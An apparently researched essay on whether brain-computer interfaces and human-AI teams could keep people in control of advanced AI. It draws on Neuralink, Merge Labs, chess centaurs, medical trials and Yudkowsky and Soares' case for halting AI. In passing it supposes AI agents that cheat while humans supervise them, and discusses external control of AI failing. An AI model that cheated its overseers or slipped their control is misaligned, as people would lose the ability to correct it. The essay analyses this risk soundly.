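In July 2026, Musk predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that humans would no longer be in control in ten, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He had told Urban that people should not develop superintelligence too far before they could merge with it. By his current forecast, they have about five years to do so, and Neuralink is still testing its implant on people with paralysis. He also predicts an "age of amazing abundance", so he may now expect the loss of control to turn out well, which would give him much less reason to want an implant that prevents it.

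### Altman's essay

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman used the word "merge" much more loosely than Musk. People might plug electrodes into their brains, he wrote, or "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already started, because people took instructions from their phones, and social media and search engines determined how they felt and what they thought. He expected superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-computer interfaces all to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first.

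Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he expected two species to fight if both wanted to dominate the planet. He wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be a biological boot loader that started up digital intelligence and then faded into a side branch of evolution. Musk had also compared humanity to a biological boot loader three years earlier.

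Humans belong to one species and still fight wars, so joining human and machine minds would not by itself make them a team. They would also have to care about each other, and Altman did not explain how merging would bring that about. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that Altman was assuming "the machines will want to bring us with them". In the chatbot version, the human and the machine become friends but their minds stay separate, so they could still compete for the same thing.

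Altman's evidence that the merge had begun is not very encouraging either. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet, was angry and unhappy more often, and missed his old attention span. The software he described steered people towards what its makers wanted. If this was an early stage of merging, people have good reason to ask who would steer whom in later stages.

He ended by calling for worldwide coordination, not for implants. By June 2025, when he wrote *The Gentle Singularity*, he no longer presented merging as humanity's best hope. He predicted that many people would go on living much as they do now, while some would probably decide to "plug in".

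### Merge Labs

Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists six founders: the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman, who takes part "in a personal capacity". Several already worked together. According to AI News' *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain computer interfaces*, Aflalo and Norman co-founded the neurotechnology company Forest Neurotech, while Blania runs Tools for Humanity and Herbig leads product and engineering there. Altman also co-founded Tools for Humanity.

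Merge Labs raised $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video game entrepreneur Gabe Newell and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* put the company's value at roughly $850 million. A source quoted in *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman’s brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* said OpenAI made the largest single investment, but OpenAI did not disclose the amount.

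In its launch statement, Merge Labs said it would connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound, and avoid implants in brain tissue. In August 2025, Altman had told reporters that he wanted to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and that the device might be "read-only". A read-only device could speed up human output, the part of the problem that worries Musk most, but the AI would remain a separate mind receiving its user's thoughts.

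Merge Labs describes its mission as bridging biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". OpenAI says it invested because brain-computer interfaces will give everyone a natural way to interact with AI. OpenAI's announcement does not mention a conflict between species or any other danger from superintelligence. Merge Labs' name recalls Altman's essay, but OpenAI has replaced the essay's argument about survival with one about convenience and new abilities.

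### Kurzweil, Wang and *Phase Lock*

Kurzweil himself joined the industry in September 2026, as an adviser on product and vision to Subsense, a four-year-old company in California. Oreskovic (2026), reporting from the launch event in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, wrote that users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once the particles reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would control them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. This is fairly close to the nanobots that Kurzweil has predicted since 2005, although these particles would enter by a different route and depend on equipment outside the head.

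At the event, Kurzweil said that people ultimately want to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that "the whole point of humans" is to reach new frontiers and expand who they are. He called smartphones a barrier that slows people's access to AI. He had once presented merger as the best protection from machines more intelligent than people, but at Subsense he recommended it as a better way to use them.

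Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and became Meta's chief AI officer in 2025, has a more personal reason for wanting implants. On a podcast in June 2025, he said he planned to wait until devices like Neuralink's worked before having children. He thinks a child's brain is so adaptable in its first seven years that children born with such devices would learn to use them in ways adults never could. He also expects AI to keep improving faster than human biology, so that people will need to connect their brains to it to stay relevant.

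Wang's point about childhood recalls Vinge's 1993 proposal for implants in animal embryos. It is also a strong reason for caution, because a baby cannot consent to brain surgery, and even an excellent device implanted at birth would be twenty years out of date by the time its owner started work.

*Phase Lock*, a manifesto published in October, makes the most elaborate case so far for brain implants as an AI safety measure (Pugnet, 2026). Saturnin Pugnet argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to direct, understand and govern it. He describes two ways to align AI with people. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, and he expects it to work for only a few more years. "Alignment-by-integration" joins human values and intentions directly to the machine through a brain-computer interface (BCI). He says people must do this during a brief "Phase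 Lock Window", before AI grows too powerful to steer, or permanently lose their say in the future.

This choice leaves out what most alignment researchers are trying to build, an AI that wants to act well. Such an AI would not need to be confined or connected to anybody's brain. Hibbard's honest accountant is as good an answer to Pugnet as it was to Kurzweil. Pugnet's timetable is also very demanding. If outside control will fail in a few years, people need a working form of integration by then, and no company is close to offering one.

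### Four reasons that people often run together

In February 2017, Musk told a conference in Dubai that a high-bandwidth interface might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem". These are separate problems, since people might control an AI and still lose all their jobs to it, or be very useful to an AI that controlled them. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces now give four reasons for building them, each with its own assumptions.

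| Reason | What must be true | Earlier form |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | The connection limits what a person and an AI can do together more than the person's brain does | Licklider's "narrow-band" people, Vinge's direct links to the brain |
| Economic relevance | A person joined to an AI does better work than the AI does alone | Vinge's hope that amplified people could keep up |
| Human control | An AI will follow people's wishes if it receives them clearly and quickly enough | Vinge's wish to guide the transition, Kurzweil's "it will be us" |
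| Brain data | Brain signals show what people value, and an AI trained on them will adopt those values | Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's methods |

The last column shows resemblance, which does not always mean influence. Musk, for example, took the phrase "neural lace", which he used for such devices in 2016, from the science fiction of Iain M. Banks. Vinge wanted people to take part in the change and influence it, while Kurzweil thought that merging would remove the need to control AI. Musk and Pugnet combine Vinge's worry that people will lose their influence with Kurzweil's answer that the machine should become part of them.

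Bandwidth is the easiest of the four to defend, because speech and typing are slow. A direct connection could greatly help a paralysed person who can do neither. Bostrom's objection still applies to everyone else, because a faster connection does little if the brain can't think any faster.

It is hard to keep people economically relevant with implants, because employers will pay for a person to work with an AI only if the person adds something. An accountant with a brain implant might do the books much faster than an ordinary accountant, but if the AI could do them as well alone, the client would save money by leaving the accountant out. Vinge thought the same competition would defeat safety rules. Where implants did help, workers might feel obliged to have brain surgery to keep their jobs.

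The argument that implants would help people keep control has a different flaw. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes this argument without Musk's numbers. It says it is hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without new breakthroughs, one of which would be "the accelerated fusion of man and machine". But someone whose AI agents rewrite a bank's software overnight loses control because they cannot check 100,000 lines of code by morning, not because typing is slow. An implant might let them give orders sooner, but they would still have to understand what the agents had done, and the agents would still have to obey.

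An interface could make those orders less reliable. OpenAI expects high-bandwidth interfaces to depend on AI systems that "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. An AI that fills the gaps in a person's instructions is partly writing them. That hardly matters if a cursor moves slightly too far, but it is a serious problem if the instruction is supposed to restrain the AI itself. Typing is slow, but it gives people time to change their minds and leaves a clear record of what they asked for.

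Pugnet's newest argument is that brain signals would let AI systems learn human intentions and values directly, whereas they currently learn about people from text, pictures and other things people have made. He also regards the brain as a blueprint for an aligned intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already mentioned a similar possibility for uploads. The argument for using brain signals may have some merit, because people often cannot explain what they want and sometimes lie.

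But nothing in a brain marks which desires are the person's values. A smoker's brain contains both a craving for a cigarette and a wish to quit, and somebody has to decide which one the AI should respect. Even an AI that learned both perfectly might not care about either. The blueprint argument is weaker still, because cruel people also have human brains.

Outside the companies, the researcher Ninon Lizé Masclef hopes to use brain activity to test AI systems. The project, described in Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef*, would measure the "cognitive distance" between AI and human imagination. This could show whether a model represents the world in a human way, but it would show less about the model's intentions, because two people can picture the same knife and want to do very different things with it.

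Companies would also have to be trustworthy with the data. The Neurorights Foundation studied 30 companies that sell brain-reading devices to consumers. According to 虎嗅网's *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), a Chinese article, all but one had unrestricted access to users' recordings, two-thirds could share them with others, and two already sold them. An AI that learned what people value from such recordings would also learn what tempts and persuades them.

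### What the companies test

All three companies plan to treat patients before they sell to anyone else. In November 2026, US regulators let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device, according to *Who will lead the Brain-Computer Interface race?* (The News International, 2026). The trial focuses on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. It is now enrolling participants and will test whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis use computers, according to *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026).

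Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reported that the company was still doing early research and admitted having a long way to go. It plans to start with medical uses and later sell to general consumers, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs*. Subsense, which has raised $27 million, also plans to start with medical uses before selling to consumers, but has so far experimented only on mice. The cap it showed at Kurzweil's event was a non-working mock-up.

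Treating patients first is sensible and consistent with sincere larger aims. Musk told Fridman that a new device always carries some risk, so the first users should be the people who stand to gain most. He wanted those patients to communicate faster than healthy people do, and asked, "While we're in there, why not?" He thought companies might consider healthy customers once thousands of patients had used the device for years with minimal risk.

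But this order is slow, and Musk founded Neuralink because he thought time was short. He told Urban that he had rejected genetics because a human takes twenty years to grow up. In 2017 he hoped to have a medical product on the market in about four years and a device for healthy people in eight to ten. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said the device for healthy people was not going to happen. The medical product is now five years late, and the ten years Musk allowed for the other device end in 2027.

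Urban warned in his article that progress could be slow. Researchers could then record about 500 neurons at once, and the Neuralink team thought an interface that changed the world might need a million. If the number doubled every eighteen months, as the number of transistors on a chip had done, it would reach a million in about 2034. But the number of neurons had historically doubled every 7.4 years, and at that rate it would take until the end of the century.

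The ALS trial may show that an implant lets a paralysed person write an email, which would be a wonderful result, but it also cannot show that an implant makes AI safer. Researchers could test the safety claim more directly by asking people with and without a fast interface to supervise AI agents that sometimes cheat, and counting how often each group catches them. Until somebody runs such a study, the claim that a faster connection improves control rests on analogy.

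### Who gains from the argument

Émile Torres thinks that talk of merging hides a wish to replace humanity. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) argues that Altman offered people only two futures in his 2017 essay, in which AI either gets rid of them or absorbs them. In 2016 Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. Torres argues that uploaded minds would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories so freely that they would blend together. In Torres's view, they would be a new species of "digital posthumans", and our species would not have survived.

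This is a fair reading of Altman's essay, which says that people will "design our own descendants", but it describes Merge Labs less well. The company is trying to exchange signals with living brains and has not announced any plan to upload them, so someone who used its device would still have a body and would still die.

Torres also predicts that rich people will never let the masses join them in a digital afterlife. But the companies have a reason to let everyone in, because they make more money that way. Musk said that everybody who wanted an AI extension could have one. Buying a device doesn't give the customer any say in how the company runs it, though, so the rich might sell implants to the whole world and still control the AI that the implants connect to.

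Altman's closest thing to a reply is a post from 1 May 2026, two months before the article appeared, in which he said OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres quotes the post and thinks Altman wrote it to calm people worried about layoffs. Altman may also have changed his mind since 2017, but he does not withdraw the earlier argument in the post, and one sentence is not much evidence either way.

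Another suspicion is that the safety story helps to raise money and attract staff. A device that everyone needs to survive superintelligence would have billions of potential buyers, far more than a device for paralysed people. In 2020, MIT Technology Review called a Neuralink presentation "neuroscience theater". Musk said at the event that its main purpose was to recruit people, not to raise money. He had also warned about AI for years before he had an implant to sell, which suggests that his fear is real. The suspicion fits Merge Labs poorly, since the company raised a quarter of a billion dollars without making the safety argument in its announcements.

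The conflict of interest is a more serious problem, because it exists even if everyone involved is sincere. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, called the deal a "circular investment". OpenAI invested in a company that its chief executive co-founded and that is building a device that could make people use OpenAI's models more. Musk is in a similar position, since he founded both Neuralink and the AI company xAI.

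An AI developer that also invests in brain-computer interfaces benefits from the claim that superintelligence is coming and nobody can stop it. The developer can use the claim both to justify building dangerous AI and to promote interfaces as the remedy. If governments did slow AI down, it would lose both benefits. Such a developer is therefore poorly placed to judge whether people really have to choose between merging and being left behind.

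A conflict of interest does not make an argument wrong, and people learn from alignment research even though AI developers pay for much of it. But outsiders can often test an alignment method on their own model, while few could examine a device inside a customer's head. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, asks what people will give up when companies become intermediaries between minds and machines. If the same company supplied the AI and interpreted the user's brain signals, only that company could tell whether the AI had done what the user wanted. People would be safer with interfaces that worked with any company's AI and kept a record that the user could inspect.

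## Can implants or human-machine teams keep people level with AI?

Implants and human-machine teams probably can't keep people level with AI for long. Implants now let some paralysed people use a computer about as fast as other people do with a mouse, but no study has shown an implant improving a healthy person's reasoning. In chess, a human partner made strong programs stronger for less than twenty years and then stopped helping. In recent medical experiments, doctors usually do better with AI than without it, but the AI often does at least as well alone.

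### How an implant reads the brain

When a neuron fires, it produces a brief voltage change that a nearby electrode can detect. A surgeon removes a circular piece of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying Neuralink's electrodes into the motor cortex, the area that controls movement. Noland Arbaugh, the company's first patient, had this operation in January 2024, according to Ashlee Vance's LIFE profile of him. An accident in 2016 had paralysed him from the neck down, and he had been using a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

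Software then has to decode the signals. Suppose one neuron fires 40 times a second when Arbaugh tries to move his hand right and 10 times when he tries to move it left. One neuron is too noisy to rely on, but a program trained on the activity of hundreds can usually infer which way he wants the cursor to go.

The brain signals an implant records drift, so the program that decodes them gradually makes more mistakes and needs retraining. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, reported that Neuralink had trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some decoders then lasted weeks instead of days, and some users needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

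Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, but many of them may pick up nothing useful. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 10 to 15 per cent worked in Arbaugh, the first patient, and 39 per cent, or about 400, in the second. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, so nothing has to be pushed into the brain. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), the company has combined recordings from 70 patients into one map, because its co-founder Benjamin Rapoport thinks a whole-brain interface depends more on data than on hardware. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so both devices sample only a tiny part of it.

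Few people have these implants. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven people had surgery at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025. By late November 2026, the company said it had worked with more than 30 participants, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

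### How fast patients can communicate

Researchers often measure cursor control by asking a person to click on one highlighted square in a grid. In a grid of 1,025 squares, the usual formula adds 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) for each correct click and subtracts 10 bits for each wrong one. Someone who makes 60 more correct clicks than wrong ones in a minute scores 10 bits per second.

In 2017, three implant users in a Stanford study scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32. Tesla North reports that people using a mouse score 8 to 10. The best implant user may now be slightly faster than most mouse users, although Antipov warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting.

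That is a great achievement for someone who cannot move their hands, but it is far below the megabit per second that Musk hoped to see within about five years when he spoke on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024. The record has tripled in nine years, and it would have to double about every two months from now on to reach a megabit per second by August 2029.

Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, a page from a Texas implant company, gives a much higher figure of more than 200 bits per second. The company got it by playing tones to sheep and decoding from their brain activity which tones they had heard. That figure measures how much information the device can carry, whereas Neuralink's also depends on how fast a person can choose a square and aim at it.

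Speech decoding has improved faster. The patient tries to say a sentence, software identifies the likely sounds from activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat, and a language model turns those sounds into likely words. The first result below comes from *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, and the two 2023 results come from the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. The home user's results come from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, and Neuralink's come from 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

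| Participant | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke patient, 2021 | 15.2 | 25.6% | 50 |
| ALS patient, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| Stroke patient, 2023 | 78 | 25% | 1,024 |
| ALS patient at home for nearly two years | 56 | Under 1% in formal tests | 125,000 |
| Neuralink participant, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |

The home user's results are the most impressive because he depended on the implant in daily life. He used it for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced almost two million words and kept a full-time job. Outside the formal tests, he rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct. Neuralink's participant was faster, but that result comes from one person's first week of use.

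Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words per minute, so somebody who can already talk would gain nothing from either device. Surgery may not always be necessary. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words*, published in June 2026, describes a newer decoder that works from outside the head, but the version Meta showed in 2025 needed a room-sized magnetic scanner.

### Sending information into the brain

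Electrodes can also send signals into the nervous system. A small current makes nearby neurons fire, and the person may feel a touch on the hand or see a spot of light. The current usually affects many neurons at once, so the sensation is crude. Cochlear implants stimulate the nerve from the ear with at most about two dozen electrodes, and many users learn to understand speech through them.

Touch can help people control a machine. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues report in *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control* (2021) that when a paralysed man could feel what a robotic hand was gripping, his median time to move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. Vision is harder to provide. A healthy optic nerve has about a million fibres, while the retinal chip in a trial that Frank Holz and colleagues reported in 2025 had 378 pixels. The trial's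 patients had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could see meaningfully better, and many could read letters again.

The speech implants read signals from the brain but don't send any back. Neuralink has patented a way to do both, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would place neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex and let them grow into it. The device would send signals to these neurons with light and read them with a camera or electrodes. This might answer Vinge's worry that a brain could not use a grid it had not grown up with, because the added neurons would grow connections into the brain. The patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

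The nearest thing to an implant that improves thinking is a memory device. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while the patients remembered pictures. They then stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's own successful attempts, and scores on short-term memory tests rose by more than a third. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the result doesn't show that the device would help a healthy person remember more, let alone reason better.

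An implant also could not simply load a skill. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The copied pattern would have to suit that person's hands, muscles, hearing and habits, which is why pianists practise with their own bodies. Jiang leaves open whether an implant might one day write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

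### Ten bits per second

Bostrom doubted that the brain could keep up with a faster connection, and researchers have since tried to measure how fast the brain works. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people express information in tasks such as typing, speaking, playing video games and memorising cards. Most of the estimates were near 10 bits per second.

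A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Blindfolded cube solving gives a similar rate. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so recognising one takes about 65 bits. An expert who studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold took in about 12 bits per second.

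The figure of 10 bits per second includes only information that affects the result. Pressing a key slightly harder does not change the text, so it adds nothing, however many muscles and neurons are involved. At that rate, everything a person expressed in a hundred years without sleep would fit on a 4-gigabyte memory stick.

Vinge put the capacity of a link to the optic nerve at about 1 megabit per second, or 100,000 times Zheng and Meister's figure. If people already receive so much more than they can act on, a wider channel alone is unlikely to make them think faster. The comparison is rough, because a raw image contains much that nobody needs, while the brain has already selected what goes into a typed sentence. But an implant that only carries signals would not speed up that selection.

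Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the 10-bit estimate leaves out most of what brains do. Someone running over rough ground, for example, continuously adjusts dozens of muscles without choosing each movement. This is a good objection to applying the estimate to the whole brain, but it is less help to anyone hoping to keep up with AI, because the brain's slow work includes writing, planning and deciding what to do.

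People may think much faster than they can speak or type. Jiang accepts that nobody has ruled this out, since every measurement so far has relied on an ordinary body, but sees reasons to doubt that the gain from an implant would be enormous. Mammal brains differ in size by several thousandfold, yet their main rhythms run at similar speeds, possibly because they all evolved to control muscles that work at similar speeds.

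Faster reading also creates a problem of consent. An implant might detect a word that someone has considered and rejected, or an angry impulse they would never act on. Neither should be treated as an instruction, so the person has to confirm what they mean, which takes time. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) models a similar limit mathematically. In the model, real consent has to happen in the person's own brain, which can exchange only as much information with a machine as it can process. The machine can therefore grow without limit while the person's ability to approve its decisions stays fixed. Kitamura assumes these limits and does not measure them, but any plan for merger has to deal with them. He suggests adding brain tissue grown from stem cells, though he expects this to put the person's identity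 at risk as the tissue gets larger.

People can still have some control at a low rate, since ten bits are enough to pick one plan from 1,024 and a single bit is enough to reject them all. The main difficulty in what Pugnet calls "the bandwidth problem" is therefore understanding the choices.

### What happened to human-computer chess

People can also work with AI without implants. Chess gives the longest record of how this turns out, because it has clear winners and programs overtook the best human players long ago. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In June 1998, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first prominent "advanced chess" match, in which each player could consult a computer during the game.

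Kasparov and Topalov drew 3–3 when each played with a computer's help. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. The computers made the play more accurate, but because both players could use them to check their calculations, Kasparov lost much of the advantage he had from calculating better.

Freestyle chess tournaments went further and allowed any mix of humans and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a famous one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method of working with their machines could beat both a strong computer and a strong player who used a computer badly. Many writers on AI and work later repeated the story as a hopeful one.

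The amateurs were good at knowing when to trust each program. They compared the programs' suggestions, noticed positions that one program tended to misjudge, and decided which lines of play deserved more computing time. These skills mattered because the programs still had weaknesses that a person could recognise. In a large 2014 tournament, human-computer teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, so people may still have been improving their teams' play.

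As chess programs improved, a person who overruled one was more likely to be wrong, and today a grandmaster who overruled the best program during a game would usually make its play worse. In 2017, a program called Zor won a freestyle tournament without a human partner. In top-level correspondence chess, which allows computers, nearly all games now end in draws because careful preparation, though it can still matter, seldom produces a win.

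The human-machine partnership in chess lasted about twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. This partly supports Vinge's hope that amplified people might keep up for a while, but chess programs improved much more slowly than today's general AI systems. On the other hand, doctors, managers and scientists often have private information to contribute, while a human chess partner has none, because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board.

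### Testing teams against AI alone

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), MIT researchers Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of work, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large improvement, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. Working together brought a gain of 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses. Creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, did better, but they supplied only about a tenth of the results.

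Most of these AI systems were far weaker than current ones, so the study is partly out of date. But if its pattern holds, adding a person should make the result worse on more tasks as AI improves.

A team can do worse than its better member if it weights their predictions badly. Suppose an AI's predictions have an average squared error of 1, a person's have an average squared error of 4, and their mistakes are unrelated. Averaging the two predictions equally gives an error of (1 + 4) / 4, or 1.25, which is worse than the AI's alone. Giving the AI 80 per cent of the weight and the person 20 per cent reduces the error to 0.8. A weaker partner can therefore help, but only if the team knows how much weaker that partner is. If the person's error rises to 100, the best combination improves on the AI by only about 1 per cent.

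Danny Halawi and colleagues found a small gain of this kind in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). They compared their AI system with the combined predictions of people on forecasting websites, on a score where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.149 and the AI 0.179. An average that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the AI scored 0.146. AI forecasters have improved a great deal since then, so the best weights today would be very different.

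Medical studies from 2025 show that people working with a stronger machine tend to do better than they would alone, but worse than the machine. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google asked 20 doctors and an AI system to list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, 302 in all. Doctors working without help included the right diagnosis about 34 per cent of the time, and the AI did so 59 per cent of the time. Doctors who could consult the AI reached 52 per cent, so they would have done better to copy its list.

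Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) tested treatment decisions, where the right answer often depends on the patient's wishes and circumstances. Among the 92 doctors in their trial, those given GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those given ordinary reference materials. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so adding a doctor made no measurable difference in this trial.

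The gap can be much larger when the people are not experts. For *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public short descriptions of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People who discussed the same cases with the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used a search engine or whatever else they normally relied on. Many left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions.

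Better training and design might close part of this gap. For example, designers could make a model prompt users for the missing symptoms, and people could learn when to accept its advice. But those improvements would mostly bring the team up to the AI's level. The team would outperform the AI only if the person also contributed something the AI lacked.

### The slowest part of the work

A human partner also takes time, even if their judgement is excellent. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that if part of a job cannot be made faster, that part eventually limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a person working at a fixed speed must do 5 per cent of a task, the whole task can never run more than 20 times faster (1 / 0.05).

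Suppose a project would take one person 100 hours. In a human-machine team, a person still spends five hours checking, and an AI does the other 95 hours of work.

| Speed of the AI compared with a person | AI alone | AI with five hours of human work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 100 times | 1 hour | About 6 hours |
| 1,000 times | 6 minutes | About 5 hours 6 minutes |

If an AI works ten times as fast as a person, a cautious company that keeps a human involved loses less than half a day. If the AI works a thousand times as fast, that company takes about fifty times as long as a competitor that leaves the human out. Vinge expected this same competitive pressure to defeat safety rules.

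An implant would help less than its supporters suggest. Suppose the person spends one of the five hours typing and reading, and the other four thinking. An implant that cut the typing and reading time to zero would raise the limit from 20 times to 25.

The company could instead cut the human share to 1 per cent, which raises the limit to 100 times but leaves one hour to check work that would have taken a person 99 hours. It could also let the AI start other projects while it waits for approval. But a thousand projects need 5,000 hours of checking, so the company would have to hire many more people or check less carefully.

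### Where people still add something

People help most when they know something the AI does not. The medical trials used written cases in which somebody had already examined the patient and chosen the important facts. A nurse may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe, or answers differently when her husband leaves the room. An AI with cameras and a good bedside manner might eventually notice these things too, but only if people let it into the room and talk to it.

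People also decide what the work is for. An AI may predict the results of an operation better than any surgeon, but the patient still has to decide whether another year of life is worth the pain. The patient can do this without keeping level with the AI, provided the AI explains the choice honestly and respects the answer, which again depends on alignment.

The best reason to keep a person in a team with an AI may be that they can stop it from doing something harmful, even if they add nothing to its results. An accountant who checks a company's books likewise slows the company down and sells nothing, but may prevent a fraud. Experiments that score only the quality of the work would not measure this benefit.

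That person would still need to recognise harm, and relying on AI may make people worse at doing so. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the AI caused it, hospitals that want doctors to catch a machine's mistakes will have to make them practise regularly without it.

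## Why do some AI safety researchers want human enhancement again?

Some AI safety researchers want human enhancement again because they have concluded that nobody alive today can align a superintelligence. They would halt AI development, use the time to produce more intelligent people, and leave the problem to those people. Most alignment researchers have not joined this group. But many now work on using AI helpers to make a human supervisor better at checking what an AI has done, which resembles Vinge's intelligence amplification (IA).

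### The plan to halt AI and enhance people

In 2006 Yudkowsky thought enhancement would probably arrive too late to help. He still thinks it probably will, unless governments stop AI development first. He and Nate Soares now consider enhancement the most promising use of the years after a shutdown, and they explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

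These researchers think alignment is solvable, but that people are nowhere near a solution and would not reliably recognize one. Alchemists often felt sure they could make gold, but they could find out they were wrong without endangering the world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone, so its builders would have to get alignment right the first time.

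A few people have managed something like this. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and expect a plan to work only when it would.

These researchers don't want to give the problem to an AI instead because, they argue, an AI that could solve what the best human researchers can't would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced people would at least start with ordinary human motives. Large changes to a brain might alter those motives, so Yudkowsky and Soares want modest changes, made slowly, to people who are visibly kind. They also accept that people could reasonably worry about such a group seizing power.

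The halt to AI development has to come first because enhanced people could not solve alignment before someone built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to need years or decades for it, even after they have grown up and learned the subject. In the book, they propose an international ban under which it would be illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without monitoring.

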